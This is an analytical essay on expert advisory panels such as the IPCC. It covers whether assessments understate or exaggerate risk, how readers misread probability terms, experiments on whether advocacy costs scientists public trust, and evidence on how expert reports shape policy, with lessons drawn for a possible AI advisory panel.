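The climate scientist James Hansen blamed "scientific reticence", an unwillingness among experts to explore extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. This matters in practice because a flood barrier designed for the middle of the range will differ from one designed with the worst case in mind. The report contained no false statement and disclosed its omissions, but the agreed range still steered readers towards complacency. The report could have included a survey of specialists, with the spread of their estimates next to the agreed range. The IPCC's procedures also allow minority reports, though authors rarely use them. Guidance for the next assessment encouraged authors to report unlikely but serious outcomes.

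Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) thought the sea-level figure was part of a pattern. They compared a range of climate projections with what later happened and argued that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a less dramatic one. In terms of the inductive-risk argument, scientists treat a false alarm as worse than a missed danger, usually without deciding to.

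The explanation is plausible but hard to prove. A projection that turns out too low may be an ordinary error rather than a sign of bias. Establishing a bias would require showing that overestimates are rarer than underestimates across a complete set of projections, including those that attracted no controversy. Three of the four authors had also written a study of the 2007 sea-level omission, so they were not new to the question.

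Other critics, including Pielke, think climate research errs towards too much drama. Many studies of climate impacts used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions rise very steeply and the world burns far more coal. Researchers and journalists often called it "business as usual". In 2020, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the scenario had become increasingly implausible and that nobody should present it as the most likely outcome. If most of the studies available to the IPCC rely on such a scenario, the panel can describe each one accurately and still give too bleak a picture overall.

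Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in the same year that actual emissions had so far tracked the scenario closely, and that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Other defenders point out that researchers can detect a strong signal more easily, and that thawing soils could release enough carbon to produce severe warming even if people emit less. IPCC authors wrote in 2021 that developments in the energy sector had made such high emissions unlikely, though they went on using the scenario. The match with past emissions is a poor defence of the scenario's later decades, when most of its assumed growth in coal would occur. The other arguments are sound, but they justify using the scenario as a clearly labelled stress test, not as a forecast.

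The complaints about caution and exaggeration can both be right because they concern different steps in the reasoning. Scientists may underestimate how fast ice responds to warming and also assume more emissions than people will produce. Two such errors would not make an assessment balanced, and a planner choosing the height of a sea wall needs to know about both.

Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes a newer study in which Galiani and colleagues used three AI language models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with its Summaries for Policymakers and with news coverage. All three models rated the policymaker summaries as more extreme than the technical ones. This is some evidence against the view that governments only water the text down. But a short summary is meant to select the most serious findings, so it may sound more extreme even if each sentence is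 faithful to its source. It exaggerates only if individual sentences overstate the evidence behind them. The agreement among the three models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train them on much of the same text.

Readers can also exaggerate the IPCC's findings, and the IPCC then has to decide whether to correct them. *Communications* (2022) recounts how a *Guardian* article interpreted two statements in the 2018 report as a warning that the world had only 12 years to limit catastrophe. Campaigners took up the phrase. Several climate scientists objected that there was no cliff edge 12 years ahead, but the IPCC issued no official clarification. Under its current communications strategy, spokespeople should avoid statements "that could be interpreted as advocacy". A spokesperson following that rule might hesitate to correct a misreading, even though doing so is part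 of an assessor's job, because a correction that plays down an alarm can look like taking sides.

### How readers understand "likely"

An accurate, well-chosen finding can still mislead if readers understand its words differently than its authors do. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as the panel defines them. In an experiment published in 2009, American volunteers read sentences from the 2007 report and stated the probability they thought each conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the authors had intended, even when they could consult the IPCC's scale. In 2014, the team reported the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentences gave the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

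A simple model illustrates why this matters. Suppose that a reader takes every probability p, in per cent, to be only half as far from 50% as the author meant:

reader's estimate = 50 + (p − 50) / 2

The size of the error is invented for the example, but its direction matches the experiments.

| IPCC term | Official meaning | Author's estimate | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 99% | 74.5% |
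| Very likely | 90–100% | 95% | 72.5% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 80% | 65% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20% | 35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5% | 27.5% |

Because of this misreading, an official who acts only on probabilities above 80% would ignore a danger that the authors think is 95% likely, while one who acts on anything above 10% would respond to a danger they think is 5% likely. The misreading makes well-established findings seem doubtful and remote possibilities seem realistic, so it doesn't consistently favour either caution or alarm. It also makes "virtually certain" and "very likely" almost indistinguishable, even though delegates may have argued over which to use.

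The volunteers in these experiments were members of the public, and delegates know the scale far better, but even specialists can misread it. In 2021, Saudi Arabia opposed the word "dominant", arguing that it was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms and that "more than 50%" meant "likely" rather than "very likely". This seems to confuse how much of the warming a cause explains with how sure the authors are. Scientists can be 95% sure that something caused more than half of a change.

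The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high". One expert interviewed for *Science for transformative change* said that when a colleague objects to a sentence, the writing team can win agreement by giving it a lower confidence rating. This is partly legitimate, because the scale is meant to reflect agreement among experts as well as the amount of evidence. But a minister who reads "medium confidence" cannot tell whether the data are thin or one author objected. Printing numbers beside the words, and giving the reason for a low rating, would help readers without requiring the IPCC to take a view on policy.

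### What observers of drafting cannot see

People who study drafting can establish which government asked for a change, what reason it gave and whether the authors accepted it. That is enough to refute former co-chair John Houghton's claim that nobody had changed a summary "for political or ideological reasons", since the deletion of the income figures is a clear counterexample. They can also find out what authors had wanted to include by comparing drafts or asking the authors.

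None of this shows whether a different summary would have led to different policy. Delegates argue hard over a sentence because they expect it to matter in later negotiations, and they may be wrong. Many of them also negotiate climate treaties, so a treaty may resemble an earlier summary because the same officials wanted the same thing in both. Hughes describes ideas passing from the negotiations to research as well as from research to the negotiations. For example, small island states pressed for the 1.5 °C limit in the negotiations before it became a major subject of research. She also recounts how other researchers traced a proposal for sharing out emission cuts from the panel's 2007 report to the UN talks in Bali. The proposal shaped the discussion, but governments rejected it.

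The delegates observed at the plenary are also unusual readers. They spend a week on some 30 pages with the authors in the room, while most politicians see a headline or a briefing. Very little research has examined what those politicians take in. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) is one exception. It surveyed British members of parliament about when global emissions must peak to meet the Paris goals.

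## Experiments and surveys on whether advocacy costs experts trust

IPCC authors and delegates argue over single words partly because they expect readers to distrust a text that seems prescriptive. Researchers have tested similar expectations by measuring whether people trust an expert who takes a position less than they trust one who does not.

John Kotcher led the best-known of these experiments. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, he had seen worries about advocacy first-hand during four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences. In the summer of 2014, he and his colleagues asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview about his work. In one version, Wilson described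 recent evidence on climate change. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants, or argued for building more nuclear plants.

Readers found Wilson about equally credible whether he reported evidence, compared policies or argued for emissions cuts at coal plants. These three versions roughly match the distinction between a finding, a set of policy options and a recommendation. Only the post about nuclear power lowered his credibility, as one of the experimenters explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The team's 2017 result is the most direct evidence against the strong claim that any recommendation reduces trust.

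The experiment could still have missed a small loss. Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a standard test will detect four times out of five is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 / n)

If Kotcher's team divided the sample evenly, about 200 people read each post, and the smallest difference the team could reliably detect was 0.28 standard deviations. They would probably have missed a loss of trust half that size.

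The experimenters suspect that the nuclear post did worse because it promoted an unpopular policy. Being specific cannot be the whole explanation, because coal is an equally specific subject. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with a scientist who wrote opinion articles. Readers found the scientist more credible for suggesting education campaigns than for giving information alone, but recommending regulation brought no such advantage. By analogy, a panel that recommended compulsory tests of AI models might gain no credibility by doing so, but it would not necessarily lose any.

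Conservatives in Kotcher's experiment thought Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Participants rated every post as more scientific than political, and they never saw the interview, in which he would have argued his case at length. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned scientists not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

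The wording of a recommendation may matter as much as its content. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites research that compared two styles of policy advice. A scientist either claimed that the evidence proved a policy right, or presented the policy as an option and admitted that one discipline covers only part of the problem. The more modest style narrowed the political gap in trust, mainly by raising trust among the people whose views the advice challenged most.

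### Endorsing a candidate

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump before the 2020 US presidential election. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affects people. In July and August 2021, he had half of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

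Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, scoring it 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. Biden supporters' scores rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second change was too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the new design, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. This matters because hostility expressed in a survey does not always affect what people do, and here they passed up information about their own health.

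The endorsement of Biden also barely changed people's views of which candidate would handle the pandemic better. UnHerd (2023) reported that *Nature* still defended its decision in an editorial after the study appeared.

The effect on an audience's average trust depends on who is in the audience. If a share s of the audience supports Trump and the rest support Biden, the average change in how well informed people think *Nature* is comes to:

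0.11 × (1 − s) − 0.85 × s

About 40% of the people in Zhang's analysis were Trump supporters, and with that share the average fall in trust was 0.27 standard deviations. In an audience with 11% Trump supporters, the average would hardly change, and a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the endorsement had not reduced trust. In an evenly divided audience, such as the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, the average fall would be 0.37 standard deviations.

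Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people were learning something about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics. It may also mean that a body with a long record of making recommendations, such as the National Academies, loses little trust by making another. But readers who dislike such a body's recommendations may have stopped trusting it years ago. The experiment would then record a small loss only because the larger one had already happened.

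Trump supporters also trusted American scientists in general slightly less. Their ratings of how informed scientists are fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their ratings of how unbiased scientists are fell by 0.16. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists in general.

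### Separating policy from party

Zhang reconciles his result with Kotcher's using Donner's proposed scale of advocacy, on which supporting a policy is milder than telling people how to vote. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Kotcher's team tested an unknown individual supporting a climate policy in 2014, whereas Zhang tested a famous journal during a pandemic, after a bitterly divisive election.

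*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), a study of scientists' behaviour on Twitter, comes closer to separating the two kinds of advocacy. In its experiment, 1,704 Americans saw five profiles of invented scientists. Each profile included a short biography and a real tweet, chosen to make the scientist look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of the neutral scientist.

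| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The neutral scientist did best overall, and the same pattern appeared in a second sample of 2,000 people. Most of the loss came from respondents on the other side politically, although Republicans also gave lower ratings to the strongly Republican scientist. That scientist's larger penalty may not reflect a difference between the parties, because the profiles used different tweets and the strong Republican's may have seemed more extreme.

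Journalists reacted similarly, which matters to advisory bodies because most people hear of a report through the press. Alabrese and her colleagues asked 135 journalists to rate three of the scientists. They rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist and the strong Democrat 5% less, though the 5% difference could be due to chance. But 62% of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones penalised the Democrat.

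In a further task, each respondent saw a single economist, who reported either economic theory or research on how certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republicans found the economist 12% less credible when the research was about migrants, while Democrats found the economist 8.6% more credible. Some versions of the economist's biography also included a political signal. Among Republicans, the words "advocate for equality" lowered credibility by about another 5%, and "proud patriot" raised it by about the same amount.

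This result suggests that avoiding recommendations may not protect an expert's credibility. The economist recommended nothing and supported no party, yet the subject of the research reduced the economist's credibility among Republicans more than the political label did. The Office of Technology Assessment had a similar experience when it reported that a near-perfect missile defence was a remote prospect. An advisory body can avoid this kind of loss only by staying away from divisive subjects, which are usually the ones governments want advice on.

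Scientists seem to overestimate how much trust they lose by speaking out. Alabrese and her colleagues told 128 scientists how much the public trusted scientists who kept quiet about politics. They guessed that trust would be 30% lower for scientists who voiced political opinions, but the measured drop was 16.6%. These guesses were about political opinions, not policy advice, but if experts make the same mistake about recommendations, they would withhold more advice than they need to in order to stay credible.

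### Marches and arrests

Thürmer and colleagues ran two experiments on protest, a more visible kind of advocacy than a social media post. In both, each participant read about one environmental scientist who was an activist and one who was not.

In the first experiment, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave interviews as a self-described neutral expert. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed about equally with the two scientists' statements. In the second experiment, with 636 Americans, police had arrested the activist for trying to block trains, while the other scientist taught, organised lectures and did research. Participants rated the activist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower than the other scientist's. Their confidence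 in the activist's findings averaged 6.7 out of 10, against 8.2 for the other scientist, and their trust in the whole research field was 0.25 standard deviations lower after reading about the activist.

The second comparison probably exaggerates how much activism lowers a scientist's ratings. The non-activist was unusually appealing, openly answering questions and providing "evidence-based information", while the description of the activist lacked these details. Participants also read about both scientists, which encouraged them to contrast the two. Even so, they rated the arrested activist well above the middle of the scale, so they were less enthusiastic about this scientist but did not reject them.

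An earlier experiment appears to contradict this one, but it did not test whether taking a side reduces a scientist's credibility. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans accounts of a protest against oil and gas drilling. They found no evidence that a scientist who joined the protest was less credible than one who only endorsed it. Both scientists had taken a side, and the third account had no scientist, so there was no neutral scientist for comparison. The scientists in the accounts also did not reduce support for drilling, which suggests that activists may not persuade people in return for any credibility they lose.

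Thürmer and colleagues acknowledge that people also protest for reasons other than persuading the public. A disruptive protest can attract press coverage or put pressure on a government even if most people dislike it. An advisory panel has less to gain from such tactics, because it already has a government's attention and needs readers on opposing sides to accept its account of the evidence.

### What people say they want from scientists

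Survey results are more encouraging. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on questions of this kind, so roughly half were in favour.

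Cologna and colleagues found that 83% of respondents wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science, but far fewer wanted them to advocate policies. *An anchor in troubled times* describes a similar gap in German surveys. In April 2020, 81% of respondents agreed that political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science, but respondents were much more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics.

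In the United States, opinion also splits by party. Thürmer and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 51% of Americans, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, said that scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

Surveys that find approval of advocacy and experiments that find lost trust can both be right, because the approval and the loss often come from different people. Cologna and colleagues found that people who already trusted scientists were much more likely to want them involved in policy, while conservatives and people on the right were less likely to. The trust of those who approve has little room to rise when a scientist speaks out, but the trust of those who disapprove can fall a good deal. In Zhang's experiment, the loss among Trump supporters was about eight times the gain among Biden supporters. At that ratio, an expert would need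 about eight pleased readers to offset each offended one, so average trust would fall even if a comfortable majority favoured advocacy.

The questions also differ. Survey respondents are asked whether scientists in general should advocate policies, and may imagine policies they like, whereas Kotcher's participants judged a particular scientist who wanted more nuclear power. Someone can also believe that scientists have every right to campaign and still read a campaigner's findings more sceptically.

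Trust in an expert may depend more on what people think of the expert's motives than on whether the expert made a recommendation. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of Americans thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. It also reviews earlier research in which people supported scientists' influence on policy more when they thought scientists had the public interest at heart. A recommendation could therefore raise or lower trust in an expert, depending on whose interests readers think it serves.

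Some people distrust experts for being close to governments, whatever the experts recommend. In *They never appear on TV*, a study of how people in Germany and South Africa view publicly visible scientists, one respondent distrusted these scientists because "they usually push government agendas". A few comments cannot show how common this view is, but it matters for the IPCC and the UN's scientific panel on AI, which have official standing because governments choose or approve their members. That arrangement may reassure diplomats but put off people who distrust their own government.

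### Trust in AI researchers

AI experts may face a different mix of risks from climate scientists. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) describes a survey in which Dror Walter and colleagues asked thousands of American adults about scientists' credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but their views of AI scientists were less politicized.

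A recommendation should offend fewer people because of their politics if the parties have not yet split over its subject. An AI panel might therefore be able to recommend more than the IPCC could for the same loss of trust, at least in the United States and while the parties have not taken opposing sides. However, it would start with less trust. Scientists who work on AI include employees of the companies that sell it, so people may judge an independent panel differently. The survey measured how people see AI researchers in general, not how they would react if one of them made a recommendation.

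Panel members' outside activities could also affect trust. The arrested scientist in the second experiment by Thürmer and colleagues lowered trust in a whole research field, so Yoshua Bengio's public campaigning on AI risk might affect how some readers see the assessment he chairs, even though it makes no recommendations. But an arrest is a much stronger provocation than a speech, and Kotcher's team found that Wilson's posts mostly did not noticeably harm the scientific community's credibility.

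### From individuals to institutions

Most of these experiments tested an invented individual whom participants encountered for only a few minutes. An institution has a history, a review process and members with different views, any of which might make readers more forgiving of a recommendation. It also has more to lose, because one mistake can damage trust in everything else it publishes. Zhang tested an institution, but reactions to a journal endorsing a candidate are a poor guide to how people would react to a panel recommending a safety test. In *'Follow the science'*, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) studied a more relevant group, the scientists who advised governments during the pandemic. They examined which of the advisers' traits and actions were associated with public trust, but this cannot isolate the effect of a single recommendation.

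The participants were also mostly ordinary Americans, and legislators and their staff might lose more or less trust than they did. Legislators and staff are more partisan, so they may react more strongly to advice that helps the other side. But they often know the institution and what to expect of it, and Zhang found smaller losses among people who expected the endorsement. The congressional staff who told the Office of Technology Assessment that recommendations were risky had relevant experience, but they were giving an opinion, and nobody had measured their own reactions.

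American results may be especially misleading for an international panel. Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence in 48 countries that liberals and conservatives differed in how much they trusted scientists, and in some other countries people on the right trusted them more. For a UN panel, the main disagreement may instead be between governments, as it was when IPCC delegates argued over sorting emissions by income. A recommendation on access to computing power, for example, could set rich countries against poor ones without causing a left-right split within them.

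Another weakness is that Zhang measured trust only minutes after people read about the endorsement, so he could not tell whether the effect would last. For a body that publishes every year, a small loss of trust might fade between reports, or it might build up as opponents quote each new recommendation against the body. Nearly all of these experiments also leave out opponents, who in practice are often the people who tell the public that an expert has become an advocate.

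Experts can lose the trust of their colleagues as well as the public. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports a concern that other scientists would doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective knowledge. Such doubts could harm an assessment even if the public did not mind advocacy, because panels depend on volunteer researchers, who might be reluctant to put their names to a campaigning document.

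A better test would give legislative staff from several parties versions of the same report from a body they already know. One group would receive only the findings, another would receive the findings and policy options, and a third would receive the findings, options and a recommendation. Researchers would measure trust immediately and again some months later. They would also record whether staff had used the report, since a recommendation that slightly lowered trust might still make the report more useful.

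## Studies that measure the influence of expert reports on policy

Advisory bodies value trust mainly because they expect it to bring influence. Influence is harder to measure than trust because governments can use a report in several ways. The American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven uses in an article summarised on AcaWiki (*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*), and researchers now usually reduce them to three. Governments can use expertise to make a choice, as when a ministry adopts the cheaper of two safety tests because a report has shown that both work. Expertise can also change how people understand a problem, for instance by persuading officials that acid rain crosses borders. Finally, it can be used to justify a choice already made, which is largely how legislators seem to have used OTA's polygraph report.

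Weiss thought that research rarely settles a decision. For it to do so, officials must face a well-defined decision, have the authority to make it and need information to make it. The research must also answer their question clearly, reach them while they are still deciding and not run counter to strong political interests. She called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". In an earlier article, she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". In a later survey of 833 government officials about university research, officials reported all three uses, in proportions that varied a good deal between policy fields.

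The distinction matters for the argument about restraint because an expert body may have little need for recommendations if it hopes to change how officials think about a risk, but may need them badly if it hopes to settle a particular vote.

### What citations record

Citations in government documents are the easiest trace of influence to count, but any of the three uses can produce them. An official who changes a decision because of a report will probably cite it, and so will one who had already decided and wants support. A report that changes how a department understands a problem may not be cited, because its main idea has become common knowledge by the time anyone acts on it. Citation counts therefore mix the three uses and probably give too much weight to justification.

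Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2016) searched a database of policy documents for mentions of 191,276 papers on climate change and found only 2,341 of them, or 1.2%. This count misses indirect use, as when a ministry cites an IPCC report that draws on thousands of papers. Yian Yin and colleagues (2021) found signs of such indirect use in 37,725 policy documents about the coronavirus pandemic. Most of the citations to research came from the World Health Organization and other intergovernmental bodies, and national governments mainly cited those bodies. This suggests that assessments matter as intermediaries between research and governments, though it does not show what governments would have done without them.

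Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) studied how American congressional committees and think tanks cite research. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. Some separation is expected because the parties take up different questions, but so little overlap could also mean that each side looked for research that supported positions it already held.

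### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces nine case studies that follow individual assessments through the disputes they were meant to inform. Two concern international agendas, on climate change and on the safety of genetically modified organisms. Four concern countries and regions, including studies of climate and biodiversity assessments in India, acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe, and the contrast between Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. The other three are local, covering coastal planning in Maine and Hawaii, rainfall forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe, and water use on the American High Plains.

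Clark and colleagues at first expected a report's influence to depend mostly on its content and its authors' links to policymakers. Halfway through their research, they decided that the process of producing the report mattered more, and that potential users must see an assessment as salient (relevant to their decisions), credible, and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their concerns). They describe a sufficient level of all three as "necessary, but not sufficient" for influence.

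Audiences can judge the same report differently. Climate assessments had much less influence in India than in rich countries, and Pearce and Mahony cite research that attributes India's low participation in the IPCC partly to suspicion that the panel might serve Western diplomacy. More rigorous science would not have removed this distrust. Perceived fairness and expertise can also conflict, since adding government nominees to a panel may make it seem fairer to the countries that sent them but less expert to scientists.

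Other case studies support the theory. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) draws on American water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, related work by Cash's group used more than 30 cases. These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because researchers usually knew which assessments had succeeded when they judged how credible or legitimate people had found them, and it is easy to find signs of credibility in a success. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that they set out to explore propositions, leaving others to test them. During the project they also widened their definition of influence from changes in policy to changes in beliefs, goals and agendas. This was sensible, since ideas take time to have an effect, but it also made influence easier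 to find.

Timing may explain some of the success that researchers attribute to the good design of assessments. In one of their own cases, acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the region's politics changed, while the assessments themselves changed less.

The theory does not settle whether an assessment should make recommendations. A recommendation could make a report more relevant to an official who has to act, but less legitimate to a government that would have to pay. The case studies did not measure these effects separately. The climate assessment they credit with transforming the issue came from a 1985 conference at Villach in Austria, whose participants went beyond findings and suggested that a task force consider a global treaty if necessary. But the political context had also become more favourable by 1985, so it is unclear how much the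 suggestion contributed.

### The ozone assessments

People who want expert panels to have more influence often cite the ozone layer as the model. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, lists the scientific assessments alongside the treaties. A three-volume assessment is dated 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Another assessment followed in 1989, and governments tightened the treaty in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992.

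Governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs before scientists had established that these gases caused the hole over Antarctica. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, contrasts this with climate change, which scientists have studied for far longer and governments have failed to control. He attributes the difference to the kind of problem, since a few companies made CFCs and substitutes were within reach, whereas nearly everyone burns fossil fuels. If he is right, the ozone treaty did not require a firm scientific consensus, and such a consensus has not been enough to produce an equally effective climate treaty.

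Assessment probably mattered more after 1987, when governments had to decide how much further to cut CFCs. Edward Parson argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the main obstacle to deeper cuts had been technical. Earlier reports by the RAND Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences had put the largest feasible cut in American CFC use at 25% and 50%, and supporters of deeper cuts lacked the expertise to rebut industry's claims. The Montreal Protocol then set up a technology panel, which drew heavily on engineers from the industries that used CFCs. In 1989 the panel reported that a nearly complete phase-out was feasible, and in 1990 governments agreed to one.

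The panel had unusual advantages. The treaty required governments to review its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene experts at least a year before each review, so each report preceded a scheduled decision. Other events also pushed governments in the same direction. In March 1988, a different expert panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. Parson's account is persuasive about how the panel removed an objection, but it cannot establish that governments would otherwise have kept CFCs for much longer.

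The ozone technology panel also makes recommendations. When a country asks to keep using a banned substance for an essential purpose, such as asthma inhalers, the panel recommends whether governments should allow it and how much. The panel has kept this role for decades, which is some evidence that an international body can make recommendations without losing its authority. But governments have already agreed on the goal and on criteria for exemptions, so these recommendations require few new judgements about what matters. A panel that proposed the goal itself would put its authority at greater risk.

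### The climate panel's 1990 and 2018 reports

Supporters of the IPCC can pair each of its first five major reports with a political result, from the UN climate convention after 1990 to the Paris Agreement after 2014. Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that without the panel, governments would not have agreed to the convention or to the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets. The sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in a chapter of *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), call the pairing far too simple and cite other researchers who find that people assert these causal links more often than they demonstrate them.

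The record before 1990 supports the sceptics. In 1988, the UN General Assembly asked the newly formed IPCC to consider what a climate convention might contain, and in 1989 it urged governments to prepare one. The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened formal negotiations that December. Governments were therefore already considering a treaty before the report was finished. They also took the negotiations away from the IPCC because, according to Pearce and Mahony, developing countries feared that Western dominance of climate science would let rich countries dictate policy. The panel later emphasised policy neutrality partly because of this worry about its legitimacy.

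The treaty also did not adopt the report's most demanding figure. The panel calculated that emissions of carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to stabilise their concentrations. In 1992, governments agreed only on a non-binding aim for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels. The report gave negotiators a common account of the problem, which counts as influence in Weiss's terms, but they decided how ambitious the treaty would be through political bargaining.

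The 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming is more likely to have changed policy. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they promised to try to stay below 1.5 °C and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of the century. In the same decision, they invited the IPCC to report on 1.5 °C. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *What Has This Book Achieved?*, see the invitation as an attempt to ease a political conflict over whether 1.5 °C was really safer than 2 °C by giving the question to experts. The IPCC made no recommendation, but it gave a more specific date than the agreement had, finding that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot.

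In April 2018, six months before the IPCC's report appeared, the British climate minister said that the government would ask its advisers to review the country's long-term target once the report was published. The advisers, the Climate Change Committee, recommended in May 2019 that Britain replace its target of an 80% cut by 2050 with net zero by the same year. Parliament made the new target law in June. The IPCC's finding and the committee's recommendation both seem to have influenced the decision, but because the recommendation depended on the finding, nobody can say how much effect the finding would have had alone. The minister's announcement also suggests that the government was already inclined to act.

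Elsewhere the link between the report and policy is weaker. Sweden's parliament had already adopted a net-zero target for 2045 in 2017, before the report. Between 2019 and the end of 2021, the share of the world economy covered by national net-zero targets rose from about 16% to about 90%, but China chose 2060 and India 2070. If the report had determined these dates, they would probably have clustered more tightly around 2050. More likely, it gave campaigners and other governments a benchmark for judging each country's choice.

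Some social scientists think the panel could now achieve more by going further. David Victor, a political scientist who helped to lead a chapter of the 2014 assessment, argued that the panel had become largely irrelevant to climate policy because it avoided controversy. Lidskog and Sundqvist want it to assess whether national policies are feasible, and they think it could do so without favouring one course of action. These proposals are reasonable, but the 1.5 °C report is some evidence against Victor's argument, because it was most influential where it gave a clear answer to a question governments had asked.

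### The experiment with Brazilian mayors

Unlike a historical case, a randomised experiment can show what governments would have done without a report. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and left the other 937 as a comparison group. An experienced local instructor presented studies of how much such letters increase payment, and the mayors took away a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned mayors and tax officials, without knowing which mayors had been invited, to ask whether their municipality used reminders.

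Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them directly with everyone else would be misleading, because they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = (difference in adoption) / (difference in attendance)

Attending raised the chance of using reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. This is the best causal evidence that research can change policy. The effect appeared in the answers of tax officials as well as mayors, so it probably wasn't caused by mayors trying to please the interviewers. But the estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 21 points.

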